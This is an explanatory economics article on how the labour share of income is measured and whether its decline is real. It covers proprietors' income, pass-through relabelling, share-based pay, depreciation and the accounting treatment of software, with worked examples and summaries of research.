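# The Long-Run Decline of the Labour Share of Income, and Whether It Is Accelerating

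## What the labour share is and why it was thought to be constant

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, software, land and the firms that hold them. Economists have argued about this division since at least 1817, when David Ricardo called finding the laws that govern it the principal problem of political economy. For much of the twentieth century they treated the labour share as roughly constant. It has since fallen in most advanced economies. In the United States it is now at its lowest level since the Second World War, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog.

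### Income as a sum

Whatever a buyer pays for a finished good ends up as somebody's income, so statisticians can calculate gross domestic product (GDP) by adding up incomes instead of sales. In *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis (2023) adds up American incomes for 2019 and gets a gross national income of about $21.8 trillion, which differs from GDP by about 1%.

| Income, United States, 2019 | Trillions of dollars | Percent of total | Labour or capital? |
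|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation of employees | 11.45 | 53 | Labour |
| Depreciation | 3.48 | 16 | Capital, in gross measures |
| Corporate profits | 2.47 | 11 | Capital |
| Proprietors' income | 1.55 | 7 | Both |
| Taxes on production, less subsidies | 1.48 | 7 | Neither by nature |
| Rental income | 0.69 | 3 | Capital |
| Interest | 0.52 | 2 | Capital |
| Business transfers and public enterprises | 0.15 | 1 | Capital |

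Profit is what a firm keeps after paying for labour, materials and interest and allowing for depreciation, the wearing out of its equipment. Capital income includes profit, interest and rent. Proprietors' income goes to the owners of unincorporated businesses. For a self-employed driver, it combines pay for driving with a return on the car. The measured labour share can change by several percentage points depending on how proprietors' income is split between labour and capital, and on whether depreciation is counted as income. The 53% in the table is a lower bound because none of the proprietors' income is counted as pay.

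### The growth rule

Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* gives the definition in its simplest form: hourly pay times hours, divided by price times output.

Labour share = (W × H) ÷ (P × Y)

W is hourly pay including benefits, H is hours worked, P is the price of output and Y its quantity. Dividing top and bottom by H leaves

Labour share = W ÷ (P × Y/H)

and Y/H is output per hour, or productivity. When a number is a ratio, its percentage growth is roughly the growth of the top minus the growth of the bottom, and the growth of a product is roughly the sum of the growth of its parts. So:

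Growth of the labour share ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of output prices − growth of productivity

In an invented economy, people work 100 hours at $30 an hour and make 1,000 units that sell for $5 each. Pay is $3,000, income is $5,000 and the labour share is 60%. The next year hourly pay rises by 4%, the price of output by 2% and productivity by 3%. The rule gives 4 − 2 − 3 = −1. Pay is now $3,120, income is 1,030 × $5.10 = $5,253, and the share is 59.4%. The share has fallen by about 1% of its previous value, or 0.6 percentage points. More hours would have raised pay and income in the same proportion and left the share unchanged.

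The labour share fell that year even though neither prices nor productivity grew faster than pay. Liberty Street Economics is therefore slightly loose in saying that a falling share means productivity, prices or both are growing faster than wages. The share falls when the combined growth of prices and productivity exceeds wage growth.

The rule uses the prices of what the economy produces, which can rise at a different rate from the prices of what workers buy. Suppose consumer prices rose by 3% in the invented year while output prices rose by 2%. Pay adjusted for consumer prices then grew by 1% while productivity grew by 3%, so anyone using the consumer index would conclude that the labour share had fallen by 2%, twice the true figure. The extra percentage point is a real loss of purchasing power, but it did not increase capital's share of domestic income. The British economist John Maynard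 Keynes (1939), in *Relative Movements of Real Wages and Output*, gave house rent and imported goods as the leading reasons the two price levels diverge. Published versions of the rule do not always make this distinction. For example, Jared Bernstein (2026), in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, uses the term "inflation growth" without specifying whose prices.

By the same rule, a falling labour share widens the gap between productivity and real hourly pay, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share* notes. Part of the gap shown in many charts, though, comes from the choice of price index.

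### How constancy became a textbook fact

The classical economists did not assume that the labour share was constant. Ricardo expected income shares to differ from one stage of society to the next, and Krämer (2010), in *The alleged stability of the labour share of income in macroeconomic theories*, finds no assumption of constancy in Adam Smith or Marx either. The idea of a constant share came from early statistics. Arthur Bowley, a pioneer in collecting British wage data, concluded in 1937 that the earned share of British income had not changed in any important way between 1880 and 1913, or between 1913 and 1924. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki combined some of Bowley's figures with those of three other researchers, and Keynes published the resulting tables.

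Keynes had believed that real wages fall when output rises, because extra output costs more per unit to produce and prices rise with that cost. If so, profit per unit should rise in a boom and labour's share should fall, but the tables showed no such fall. Keynes called the stability of labour's share "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. He called the result "a bit of a miracle" because he saw no reason why changes in cost and changes in competition should offset each other so exactly.

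The evidence for constancy looks weaker today. The figures cover only manual workers' wages and leave out salaries. The British share was fairly steady, staying between 40.7% and 43.7% from 1911 to 1935. But the American share rose 4.4 points in four years, from 34.9% in 1919 to 39.3% in 1923, which is close to the total decline of about five points that Karabarbounis reports for the United States between 1929 and 2022. Kalecki described his wage total as hypothetical, and Krämer cites a contemporary estimate that the national income figures of the time could be wrong by up to 20%. Lebergott (1964), in *Factor Shares in the Long Term*, concluded that the longer American series, which ran back to 1850 or 1900, could not be used to show whether labour's share was constant, because the people who built them had filled gaps by assuming that various ratios stayed constant.

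Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, turned the observation into a requirement for theory. In 1957 he wrote that any satisfactory model of growth must account for "remarkable historical constancies", and in 1961 he listed six "stylised facts", a phrase that stuck. Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, reproduces the list:

- Output and productivity grow at a steady trend rate.
- Capital per worker keeps rising.
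- The rate of profit on capital is steady.
- So is the ratio of capital to output.
- Wages and profits keep steady shares of income wherever investment keeps a steady share of output.
- Growth rates differ widely between countries.

Kaldor noted that if the labour share is constant, real wages rise in proportion to productivity, because the share's growth rate equals real wage growth minus productivity growth.

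Kaldor argued openly that a theorist may start from broad tendencies without vouching for their historical accuracy. Smith remarks that he offered little evidence for stability beyond a couple of casual references. Krämer checked the main one, a British study by Phelps Brown and Weber, and found that the earnings share in it was 55% from 1870 to 1914, rose eleven points to 66% by 1924 and stayed there until 1938.

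In 1958 Robert Solow, the American economist whose growth model became the standard one, asked whether the American labour share had been unusually stable between 1929 and 1954. An average over many industries varies less than the individual industries' shares, because some of their movements cancel out. Solow found that the economy-wide share had been no steadier than this cancelling alone would make it, and suggested that its apparent constancy "may be an optical illusion". *One of the things we know that ain't so* repeats the test on 35 industries from 1958 to 1996 and confirms the result, finding that industry shares tended to move together, which made the aggregate less steady. On this evidence, no special force held the economy-wide share in place, though it may still have drifted very little.

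The claim that the labour share is constant spread more widely than the doubts about it. In his 1948 textbook, Paul Samuelson wrote that wages always seemed to come to about two-thirds of total income. The 1964 edition called this regularity Bowley's Law, though Samuelson had reservations about it. The belief also mattered politically because, as Krämer points out, it implied that unions were wasting their effort when they tried to raise labour's share. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, a 2019 recheck from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, finds that most of Kaldor's list still broadly holds, but that the American labour share began to fall in 1990.

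### Why the standard production function fixes the share

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The best-known one carries the names of the mathematician Charles Cobb and the economist Paul Douglas:

Y = A × K^a × H^(1−a)

K is capital, A is the level of technology and a is a fixed number between zero and one. In this formula 1% more hours always yields (1−a)% more output, so the last hour worked adds (1−a) × Y/H. A firm in a competitive market hires until an hour's pay equals the value of what that hour adds:

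W = P × (1−a) × Y/H

Multiplying both sides by H and dividing by P × Y gives a labour share of 1−a, which doesn't depend on capital or technology. If a is 0.4, a 10% rise in capital raises both productivity and hourly pay by about 4%, so the labour share stays at 60%.

An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly one explains a constant labour share. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms use 1% more capital per hour of work, so the ratio of labour spending to capital spending stays the same. The share can change if the elasticity is not one, or if firms have the power to set their own prices or wages.

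Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, write that Cobb and Douglas proposed their production function partly because it captured the constant shares of the time. But in Krämer's account, Douglas wanted a formula for output, and Cobb pointed out what it implied for shares. Either way, agreement between the function and a steady labour share is weak evidence for both, since economists valued the function for producing a steady share. Kaldor thought his facts refuted the theory that later textbooks associated with them.

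### Share, pay and inequality

A fall in labour's share, a fall in pay and a rise in inequality can each happen without the others, though people often confuse them.

If an economy's income grows from 100 to 150 while total pay grows from 60 to 84, the labour share falls from 60% to 56%, even though workers as a group are 40% better off. If income instead shrinks from 100 to 90 in a recession while pay falls from 60 to 57, the share rises to 63%, even though workers are worse off. The share has often risen in actual recessions, because profits usually fall by a larger proportion than pay.

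*Declining Labor Shares of GDP*, from the Washington think tank CEPR, estimates that labour's share of American GDP fell by 2.6 percentage points between 1979 and 2019, and that wages would have been 4.8% higher without the fall. That is a significant loss for workers, but much too small to explain four decades of slow wage growth.

The link to inequality is stronger, but still loose. According to Platypus Economics' *No, the K-Shaped Economy Isn't Over*, the top 1% of Americans receive about a tenth of labour income and over half of capital income. At those proportions, moving five points of national income from labour to capital would raise the top 1%'s share of national income by roughly two points. Inequality can also rise within labour income. Executives' salaries count as labour income, and Money and Banking attributes a big part of the increase in American inequality to the earnings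 of the very highest paid. Workers with pension funds also receive capital income. For reasons like these, Karabarbounis treats the labour share as a potentially poor proxy for inequality.

### The dispute over what a fall means

The record lows of 2026 revived an old argument about whether workers lose when the labour share falls. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026) that they need not. He accepts the fall for the sake of argument, but points out that total labour compensation after inflation is at a record high and has grown fairly steadily outside recessions. Compensation per member of the labour force shows a similar but noisier pattern. He suggests that capital may have become more productive, so that more of the new output goes to its owners at first, while better equipment also raises the demand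 for labour. He grants that pay would be even higher if output had grown as much with constant shares, but considers that comparison pointless. He also acknowledges that the data are consistent with his explanation but don't prove it.

In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Trelysa Long (2026) examined where labour's lost share of income went. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68%, while rental income, which the national accounts credit largely to homeowners, rose by 92%, and taxes on production and imports rose by 87%. So part of the lost share went to homeowners and part to the government. This is a fair correction to the view that income is divided between only two classes. But after-tax corporate profits rose by 113%, faster than either rental income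 or these taxes, and the wage figure omits benefits, which belong in the labour share.

Long's other point, that dividends and interest grew by only 52% because companies kept most of their additional profit for investment, is much weaker. Retained profit is still shareholders' income, because they own the equipment it buys and receive the returns later. An example from Karabarbounis shows how leaving it out distorts labour's share. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and firms get 40. If firms pay out 20 and spend 20 on equipment, leaving out the equipment makes labour's share look like 75%. If they had paid out 30 and invested 10, it would look like 67%, with nobody's pay any different. The Cato Institute's *Capitalists of the World Aren’t Uniting Against Workers* (2026) objects to the two-class picture because share ownership is spreading, but the concentration of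 capital income at the top limits this argument.

Bernstein, who advised President Biden on economics, sees the same fall as a warning. The share falls only when productivity grows faster than real average pay, so it is a rough guide to whether growth goes to "paychecks (labor) or portfolios (profits)". He thinks it significant that the share kept falling while unemployment was low, when workers should have been able to bargain for more. He concedes that tax-driven changes in how owners report income account for about a third of the decline, and that median pay is a better measure of how ordinary workers are doing.

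Settling the disagreement requires knowing what workers would have earned without whatever lowered the labour share. In the earlier example, income grew from 100 to 150 while pay rose from 60 to 84. If better machines made some of that growth possible, and income would have reached only 130 without them, pay at the old share of 60% would have been 78, so workers are ahead by 6. If income would have reached 150 anyway, and firms used greater power over prices or wages to keep more of it, pay at the old share would have been 90, so workers are behind by 6. Tabarrok's rising compensation and Bernstein's falling share are consistent with both cases, and only evidence on why the share fell can distinguish them.

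## Whose income counts as pay for work

Wages, salaries and benefits belong in the labour share. It is harder to classify the income of people who own the business they work in, and of employees paid partly in company shares. In the United States, both groups have changed how they take their income since the 1980s, which makes the labour share appear to have fallen further than it has.

### Three answers from one year's accounts

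In 2019 American employees received $11,448 billion in compensation and GDP was $21,521 billion. Those two figures, which Karabarbounis takes from the national accounts, give a labour share of 53.2%. Two adjustments to the denominator raise it by almost nine points:

| Denominator | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 11,448 ÷ 21,521 | 53.2% |
| GDP without proprietors' income (1,554) | 11,448 ÷ 19,967 | 57.3% |
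| GDP without proprietors' income or taxes less subsidies on production (1,480) | 11,448 ÷ 18,487 | 61.9% |

Removing proprietors' income amounts to assuming that it splits between labour and capital in the same proportion as everything else. Call employees' compensation L, total income T and proprietors' income A. If labour gets a fraction s of A as well as of the total, then

s = (L + s × A) ÷ T, which rearranges to s = L ÷ (T − A).

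For 2019 this assigns $891 billion of the $1,554 billion to labour. Adding that to the $11,448 billion gives $12,339 billion, which is again 57.3% of GDP. The same reasoning applies to production taxes such as sales tax, which go to the government and not to workers or owners.

If all proprietors' income counted as pay, labour's share of GDP would be 60.4% instead of 53.2%. That gap is about as large as the whole decline since the Second World War that Karabarbounis reports. But a rule that assigns the same fraction of proprietors' income to labour every year mainly affects the level of the share. It changes the trend only if proprietors' income grows or shrinks relative to the rest of the economy. If the fraction drifts over time, the rule can produce a trend by itself.

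### Rules for the self-employed

Suppose a self-employed driver clears $50,000 in a year after paying for fuel and repairs, and works 2,000 hours. The tax authority sees only the total, with no split between pay for the driving and the return on the car. Suppose also that employed drivers earn $20 an hour and that 70% of the income of taxi firms goes to labour. The amount that counts as pay depends on the rule:

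| Rule | Pay, if income is $50,000 | Pay, if income is $36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is capital income | $0 | $0 |
| Same hourly pay as employees | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Same labour share as firms | $35,000 | $25,200 |

Karabarbounis considers treating all self-employment income as capital income the least satisfactory approach. He prefers the same-share rule to the same-wage rule because he sees no reason why the technology of driving passengers should change when the driver stops being an employee, and because many people value working for themselves, so the same-wage rule implies that they are better off than employees. The same-wage rule also fails in a bad year. If the driver earns only $36,000, the rule still counts $40,000 as pay, leaving the car with an apparent loss of $4,000.

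The choice of whose income to count matters most where many people work for themselves. Early researchers often counted only employees' compensation, and on that measure labour's share was higher in rich countries than in poor ones. As Grossman and Oberfield recount, Douglas Gollin showed in 2002 that self-employment could account for this pattern. Suppose labour earns 65% of the income of every business in two countries, but the self-employed produce 10% of income in one country and 50% in the other. Employees' compensation is then 58.5% of income in the first country and 32.5% in the second. After adjusting for self-employment, Gollin found no systematic relationship between a country's income per person and its labour share.

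### The official American rule

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the same-wage rule, multiplying the hours that proprietors work by the average hourly compensation of employees in the nonfarm business sector. An alternative is to estimate the return on proprietors' capital, subtract it from their income and count the remainder as pay. The BLS's *Estimating the U.S. labor share* explains that this method would require annual data that arrive with a long lag, while the headline series is quarterly.

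Under the BLS rule, the official labour share equals the employees' share multiplied by one plus the ratio of self-employed hours to employee hours. It therefore falls whenever self-employed hours shrink relative to employee hours, whatever happens to the income of the self-employed. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, measured this effect by comparing averages for two periods. In the table, the pay credited to proprietors is the official share minus the employees' share. Because of rounding, the changes may differ slightly from the differences between the figures shown.

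| Percent of nonfarm business value added | 1948–87 | 2010–12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' compensation | 57.1 | 53.3 | −3.9 |
| Pay credited to proprietors | 7.5 | 5.0 | −2.5 |
| Official labour share | 64.6 | 58.3 | −6.4 |
| Proprietors' whole income | 9.0 | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Labour share, subtracting a return on proprietors' capital | 62.9 | 59.3 | −3.6 |
| Labour share, same-share rule | 62.7 | 58.1 | −4.7 |

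Proprietors' income hardly fell, but the part that BLS counted as pay dropped from about 83% to 60%. The self-employed worked about 14% of all hours in 1948 and 8.5% in 2012, so their income per hour was rising faster than employees' pay, and the rule assigned the difference to capital. The earlier figure was also too high. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, and two in 1991, BLS credited proprietors with more pay than their entire income, which implied that their vans, tools and shops earned less than nothing.

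The labour share fell by 2.8 and 1.7 percentage points less on the two alternative measures than on the official one, gaps equal to 44% and 27% of the official fall. Elsby and colleagues put the gap at about a third of the official fall. Underreporting of income is unlikely to change this estimate much. They cite an estimate that as much as 57% of nonfarm proprietors' income was left off 2001 tax returns, but changes in underreporting do not match the timing of the labour share's decline.

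In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, DiSalvo and York estimate that the share of proprietors' income that BLS implicitly counts as capital income rose from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half in 2026. They point out that proprietors' income has been a fairly stable share of total income since the late 1980s, so splitting it in fixed proportions could not have caused the recent decline in the labour share.

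Their own account of the long run has a similar problem. They find that employees' compensation, as a share of income after depreciation and taxes, rose from 69% in the late 1940s to about 75% in the 1970s, then fell to 68.3% in the second quarter of 2026. They call this a round trip, but labour's share is back where it started only if everything proprietors earned was a return on capital. Proprietors' income fell from about 18% of the total in the 1940s, when far more Americans farmed their own land, to 9.1% now. Under the same-share rule, these figures give a labour share of about 84% in the late 1940s and 75% in 2026.

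### Salaries that became profits

Many researchers avoid the problem by studying only corporations, which report wages and profits separately. However, the owners can choose whether to report their income as wages or profits.

An ordinary American company, a C corporation, pays corporate tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on dividends. S corporations and partnerships, known as pass-through businesses, pay no corporate tax, and their owners report the profit on their personal tax returns. For a doctor who owned a practice in 2017 and faced the top tax rates, the total tax on another $100,000 from the practice would have been $50,470 as a dividend from a C corporation, $43,400 as a salary, and $39,600 as the profit of an S corporation. Doctors therefore had reason to take salary rather than dividends from a C corporation, but profit rather than salary from an S corporation.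 The law requires S corporation owners to pay themselves a reasonable salary, but the tax authority rarely challenges the amount.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made the pass-through form much more attractive by lowering personal tax rates and raising the burden on C corporations. When a doctor switches to an S corporation and relabels $100,000 of salary as profit, compensation falls and corporate profits rise by that amount, although the doctor sees the same patients. A consultant who leaves a corporation to join a partnership drops out of the corporate figures, because the national accounts record partners' earnings as proprietors' income. The BLS measure covers partners but counts their labour income at an average employee's hourly pay, which is a small part of what a successful lawyer or consultant earns from the work.

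Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, used tax records to estimate how much pay was relabelled as profit. They compared wages and profits before and after the switch at 183,000 firms that changed from C to S corporation between 2000 and 2012, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes common to all firms in a given year. In the year of the switch, wage payments fell by 2.29% of sales and profits rose to match. Technology does not change that abruptly, so they interpret the shift as relabelling. The shift was largest in small firms, at about 3% of sales for those selling less than $500,000 a year, and absent in firms selling more than $100 million.

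Weighting these effects by the sales of firms of each size gives 1.22% of all S corporation sales. Those sales were $8.12 trillion in 2017, so about $99 billion of reported profit was actually pay. Counting it as pay raises the corporate labour share by 0.89 percentage points.

The partnership adjustment treats the growth of partnerships relative to GDP since 1986 as if it had taken place inside the corporate sector. This adds $716 billion of labour income and $1.07 trillion of value added to the 2017 figures. About 67% of the added value goes to labour, compared with 57.9% in the official corporate figures, because so many of the partnerships are law firms, consultancies and financial firms with little equipment. The adjustment raises the corporate labour share by 0.79 percentage points.

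With both adjustments, the corporate labour share fell from 62.9% in 1978 to 59.5% in 2017, a drop of 3.4 points instead of 5.0. Relabelling and the move out of the corporate sector therefore account for about a third of the measured fall. When Smith and colleagues varied their assumptions, this estimate ranged from about a quarter to two-fifths. The adjustments also change the timing, with the whole decline coming after the early 2000s.

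The partnership figure is less secure than the S corporation figure. Partners do not have to pay themselves a salary, so there is no wage record from which to measure relabelling. Smith and colleagues assumed that partners would have taken the same share of their income in wages as owners of similarly sized S corporations. The S corporation estimate also has a weakness, because firms choose whether to switch. Firms with the most to gain may switch first, which would make the estimate too high. But the tax authority can easily compare a switcher's new salaries with its old returns, so these firms may also relabel more cautiously than others.

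Evidence from individual industries supports the mechanism. The number of law firms organised as S corporations rose from 25,000 in 1994 to 113,000 in 2016, while the number organised as C corporations fell. Professional and technical services, outpatient health care and a group of financial firms account for more than half of the total adjustment.

Bernstein concedes that tax-driven reporting explains a third of the decline in the corporate labour share. That figure comes from a 2026 post by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, two of the four economists behind the 2022 estimate. They again place most of the missing pay in professional services, finance and health care. The post updates their earlier result but is not an independent check on it. Platypus Economics calls it "a meaningful correction".

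### Is an owner's profit pay?

The adjustments by Smith and colleagues cover only what owners would have called wages if they ran C corporations, but the owners' contribution may be much larger. Grossman and Oberfield describe earlier work by the same group, which found that the profits of pass-through firms drop steeply when an owner retires or dies prematurely. That evidence suggests that as much as three-quarters of pass-through profit is a return to the owner's labour.

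Anmol Bhandari and Ellen McGrattan (2021) instead treat this profit as a return on sweat equity, the value that owners build up in a business with their own time, such as a reputation or a client list. On this view, a dentist who spent ten years attracting patients earns part of this year's profit from an asset rather than from this year's dentistry. The fall in profits after an owner's death is consistent with both views, because a client list also loses value when nobody looks after it. If a buyer would pay for the practice after the dentist left, some of its profit was a return on something that could be owned. Under both views the profit comes from the owner's past or present work, so the disagreement is partly over whether the labour share should measure pay for this year's hours or everything people earn from their own effort.

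### Pay in shares

Employees can receive capital income for their work too. If a firm gives an engineer a $150,000 salary and $100,000 of stock options, the salary enters employees' compensation at once. The options enter only if the engineer pays ordinary income tax on them, and only when that tax falls due. Options taxed as capital gains never appear as pay. Karabarbounis cites an estimate by Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan that between a third and a half of stock options are taxed this way.

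Those three economists add the value of new share grants to wages in American manufacturing. Share-based pay equalled 7% of manufacturing value added in 2019, according to their abstract, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026). Including it reduces the fall in labour's share of manufacturing income since the 1980s by 32%. It also removes almost all of the fall in the share going to highly skilled workers, which drops from 17% to 11% when share-based pay is left out.

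Marginal Revolution is only partly right to explain the correction as capital gains that are really labour income. If the engineer's shares double in price after the engineer owns them outright, the gain is an ordinary return on an asset, and anybody else holding the shares would have made it. Eisfeldt and her co-authors avoid this confusion by counting the value of the shares when the firm grants them. Their figures cover only manufacturing, so the 32% does not apply to the whole economy.

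Share-based pay can also make the official figures jump, because options count as wages when employees exercise them and can be worth far more in a stock market boom. Elsby and colleagues trace about half of the rise and fall in the employees' share between 1998 and 2003 to investment banking and the technology industries, although these industries produce only a small share of output.

### How much of the fall remains

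Each of the three corrections removes about a third of a measured fall, but they cannot be added together to account for all of it. Elsby and colleagues correct the BLS series up to 2012, Smith and colleagues correct the corporate sector up to 2017, and Eisfeldt and colleagues correct manufacturing alone. The corrections also overlap, because the law partners whom BLS credits with an average wage belong to the same partnerships that Smith and colleagues move back into the corporate sector.

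Since 2000 the rule for the self-employed has made little difference to the trend in the labour share. Karabarbounis estimates that between 2000 and 2022 the labour share of the whole economy fell by 2.3 percentage points a decade under the same-share rule, and by 2.6 points if proprietors are assumed to earn the same as employees. Between 1929 and 1945, when self-employment was changing fast, the two rules gave trends in opposite directions.

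The latest fall is too large for these corrections to explain. The official share fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8% in the second, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. If the self-employed still work about 8.5% of all hours, as they did in 2012, their hours would have had to drop by about a fifth in three months for the BLS rule alone to cause that fall.

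The labour share has fallen since 2019 even if all proprietors' income is counted as pay. Employees' compensation was 53.2% of GDP in 2019. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 50.4% of gross domestic income, which measures the same total by adding up incomes, according to DiSalvo and York. Proprietors' income fell from 7.2% to 6.7%, so the combined share fell from 60.4% to 57.1%. Relabelling inside S corporations could explain that fall only if their owners were reporting more than $1 trillion a year of additional pay as profit. Smith and colleagues estimated the relabelled amount at $99 billion for 2017. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) reports that the decline since the pandemic appears under different measures and definitions and in many industries, whereas relabelling is concentrated in skilled services.

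Share-based pay could matter more, because a firm can increase its grants quickly and the accounts record them late or never. But to explain the whole fall in the second quarter of 2026, the annual rate of uncounted grants would have had to rise by roughly $200 billion within three months. If the grants contributed, part of the fall should reverse as employees pay income tax on their shares and the accounts begin to count them.

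## What counts as output

Economists disagree as much about which measure of output to use as about whose income counts as pay. Most researchers divide labour income by gross value added, which includes the output firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Since 1999 it has also included software that firms buy or write for their own use. For the whole economy, it includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Excluding any of these changes the level of the labour share, and excluding some also changes how far it has fallen.

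### Depreciation

The gross labour share counts depreciation as income and the net share subtracts it first. Leaving proprietors' income and production taxes out of American GDP gave a gross share of 61.9% for 2019. Subtracting $3,480 billion of depreciation as well raises it to 76.3%. In general,

Net labour share = gross labour share ÷ (1 − d)

where d is depreciation as a fraction of gross income. The two shares follow different trends only if d changes, and d has risen because firms now own more things that wear out quickly.

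An investor who spends $1,000 on a building that lasts 50 years loses about $20 of its value each year, and so needs $70 of income from it in the first year to earn 5%. If the $1,000 goes into software that lasts four years, the loss is $250 and the investor needs $300. An economy that moves from buildings to software therefore pays more of its gross income to capital, even if investors earn the same return as before.

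Labour's share of gross output can fall without owners gaining, because depreciation can take a larger part of output. If an economy produces 100, loses 10 to depreciation and splits the other 90 into 60 in pay and 30 in profit, the gross labour share is 60% and the net share is 66.7%. If depreciation rises to 16 and the remaining 84 is split in the same proportions, pay is 56 and profit is 28. The gross share falls to 56%, while the net share stays at 66.7%.

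Bridgman (2014), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, compared the gross and net labour shares of American corporations. Between 1975 and 2011 the gross share fell by 9% of its starting value and the net share by 6%. The gross share ended at its lowest recorded level, while the net share was no lower than it had been in the 1950s and 1960s. The net share was at its 1975 level as recently as 2008, so its whole decline came in the three years around and after the financial crisis. The difference is larger in some other countries. Italy's gross share fell by 12% between 1980 and 2010, but its share after depreciation and production taxes did not fall at all. Japan's net share rose while its gross share slipped. In the 2018 published version, Bridgman adds that American inequality moves with the gross share but not with the net share.

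Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, covers the seven largest advanced economies from 1948 to 2010 and finds a similar pattern, in which capital's net share fell until the mid-1970s and then recovered. His decade averages for the United States cover the private economy after subtracting depreciation and production taxes. The labour row below is 100 minus his capital shares, and rounding affects the totals.

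| Percent of US private net income | 1950s | 1970s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 72.7 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Capital in housing | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| All other capital | 22.0 | 18.6 | 19.4 |

The economist Dean Baker extends the comparison to 2023 in CEPR's *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024). Labour's share of corporate net value added was 67.7% in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023. Baker blames most of the typical worker's loss on higher pay for executives, financiers and professionals.

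Baker's two figures are almost identical, but by his own account the share rose in the 1960s and 1970s, stayed high through the 1990s and then fell back to where it began. Grossman and Oberfield report that the gross and net shares of corporations outside finance both fell by six to seven points between the 1980s and the 2010s. So after subtracting depreciation, labour's share is not unprecedentedly low, but it has still fallen in recent decades. The starting date also explains most of Bridgman's dispute with Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World* (2014) that gross and net shares generally declined together. Their data begin in 1975, when, according to Rognlie, labour's net share was close to its postwar peak in most of the countries he studied.

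Whether the gross or net share is better depends on the question. Nobody can consume depreciation, so Bridgman and Rognlie prefer the net share for questions about how income is distributed. Rognlie grants that the gross share matters to people whose jobs software has replaced. A travel agency that replaces its agents with software may pay much of what it saves on their wages to software engineers, and the agents' loss shows up in that industry's gross share.

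Karabarbounis prefers the gross share because replacing worn-out capital uses up resources and so belongs in a description of production. Statisticians also have to estimate depreciation, which makes the net share less accurate. Rognlie partly agrees. He distrusts the sudden rise in measured depreciation before the mid-1970s, when much of the gap between the gross and net shares opened, but he considers the long-run rise robust. Karabarbounis also argues that one year's net income is a poor measure of owners' welfare, because owners care about everything they will be able to consume in the future. One year's gross income has the same defect, so this is a reason for caution with both shares rather than for choosing the gross one.

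### Software and other intellectual property

Until 1999, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, treated a firm's spending on software like its spending on electricity, as the purchase of something used up within the year. In 1999 it began to count software as investment, and in 2013 it did the same for research and development (R&D) and for artistic originals such as films and books. It applied both changes to past years too.

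Suppose a firm has sales of $1,000, pays $600 in wages and spends $100 on software, its only other expense. Under the old rule, its value added is $900 and its labour share is 66.7%. Under the new rule, the software is an asset, so value added is $1,000 and the labour share is 60%. If the firm's own programmers write the software instead, the new rule adds their work to the firm's output as an asset it produced for itself. In both cases, the labour share falls because wages don't change and the BEA assigns all of the added income to capital.

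The effect grew because this kind of investment rose from 8% of all investment in 1947 to 27% in 2017. The two revisions raised measured GDP by 1.3% for 1947 and 5.65% for 2017. The first four rows of this table are Koh and colleagues' figures for private industries. The last two rows are compensation divided by value added, with none of the proprietors' income counted as pay.

| Private industries, billions of dollars | 1947 | 2017 |
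|---|---|---|
| Employees' compensation | 110.4 | 8,478.3 |
| Value added, old rules | 214.2 | 16,202.6 |
| Investment in intellectual property | 2.0 | 829.1 |
| Value added, current rules | 216.2 | 17,031.7 |
| Labour share, old rules | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| Labour share, current rules | 51.1% | 49.8% |

Under the current rules labour's share fell by 1.3 points in seventy years, and under the old rules it rose by 0.8.

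Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, conclude that the change in accounting entirely explains the observed decline. Their measure for the whole economy splits proprietors' income between labour and capital in the same proportions as other income. On this measure, the labour share falls from 54.2% in 1947 to 51.0% in 2017, with a low of 49.5% in 2010. When they undo the revisions, the share has no trend and averages 54.2%. As a check, they compare this reconstruction with data the BEA released before March 1999, and the two series move almost identically. R&D accounts for the decline before the 1980s and software for the decline since.

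They also find that intellectual property explains the gap between the gross and net labour shares. Under the old accounting rules, neither share has a trend. The gap opens only when the accounts include software and research, which lose value quickly. Bridgman's correction and theirs therefore largely remove the same thing, so adding them together would double-count the overlap.

Their conclusion depends on fitting one straight line to the whole period. If a labour share rises from 60% to 64% over 35 years and then falls back to 60% over the next 35, the best straight line through the whole period is flat, even though the share fell throughout the second half. Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025) make this objection in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline*, using the same American data. They find a clear decline in recent decades whether or not intellectual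 property counts as investment. An earlier working paper, Barkai's *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization*, dates the start of that decline to the early 1980s.

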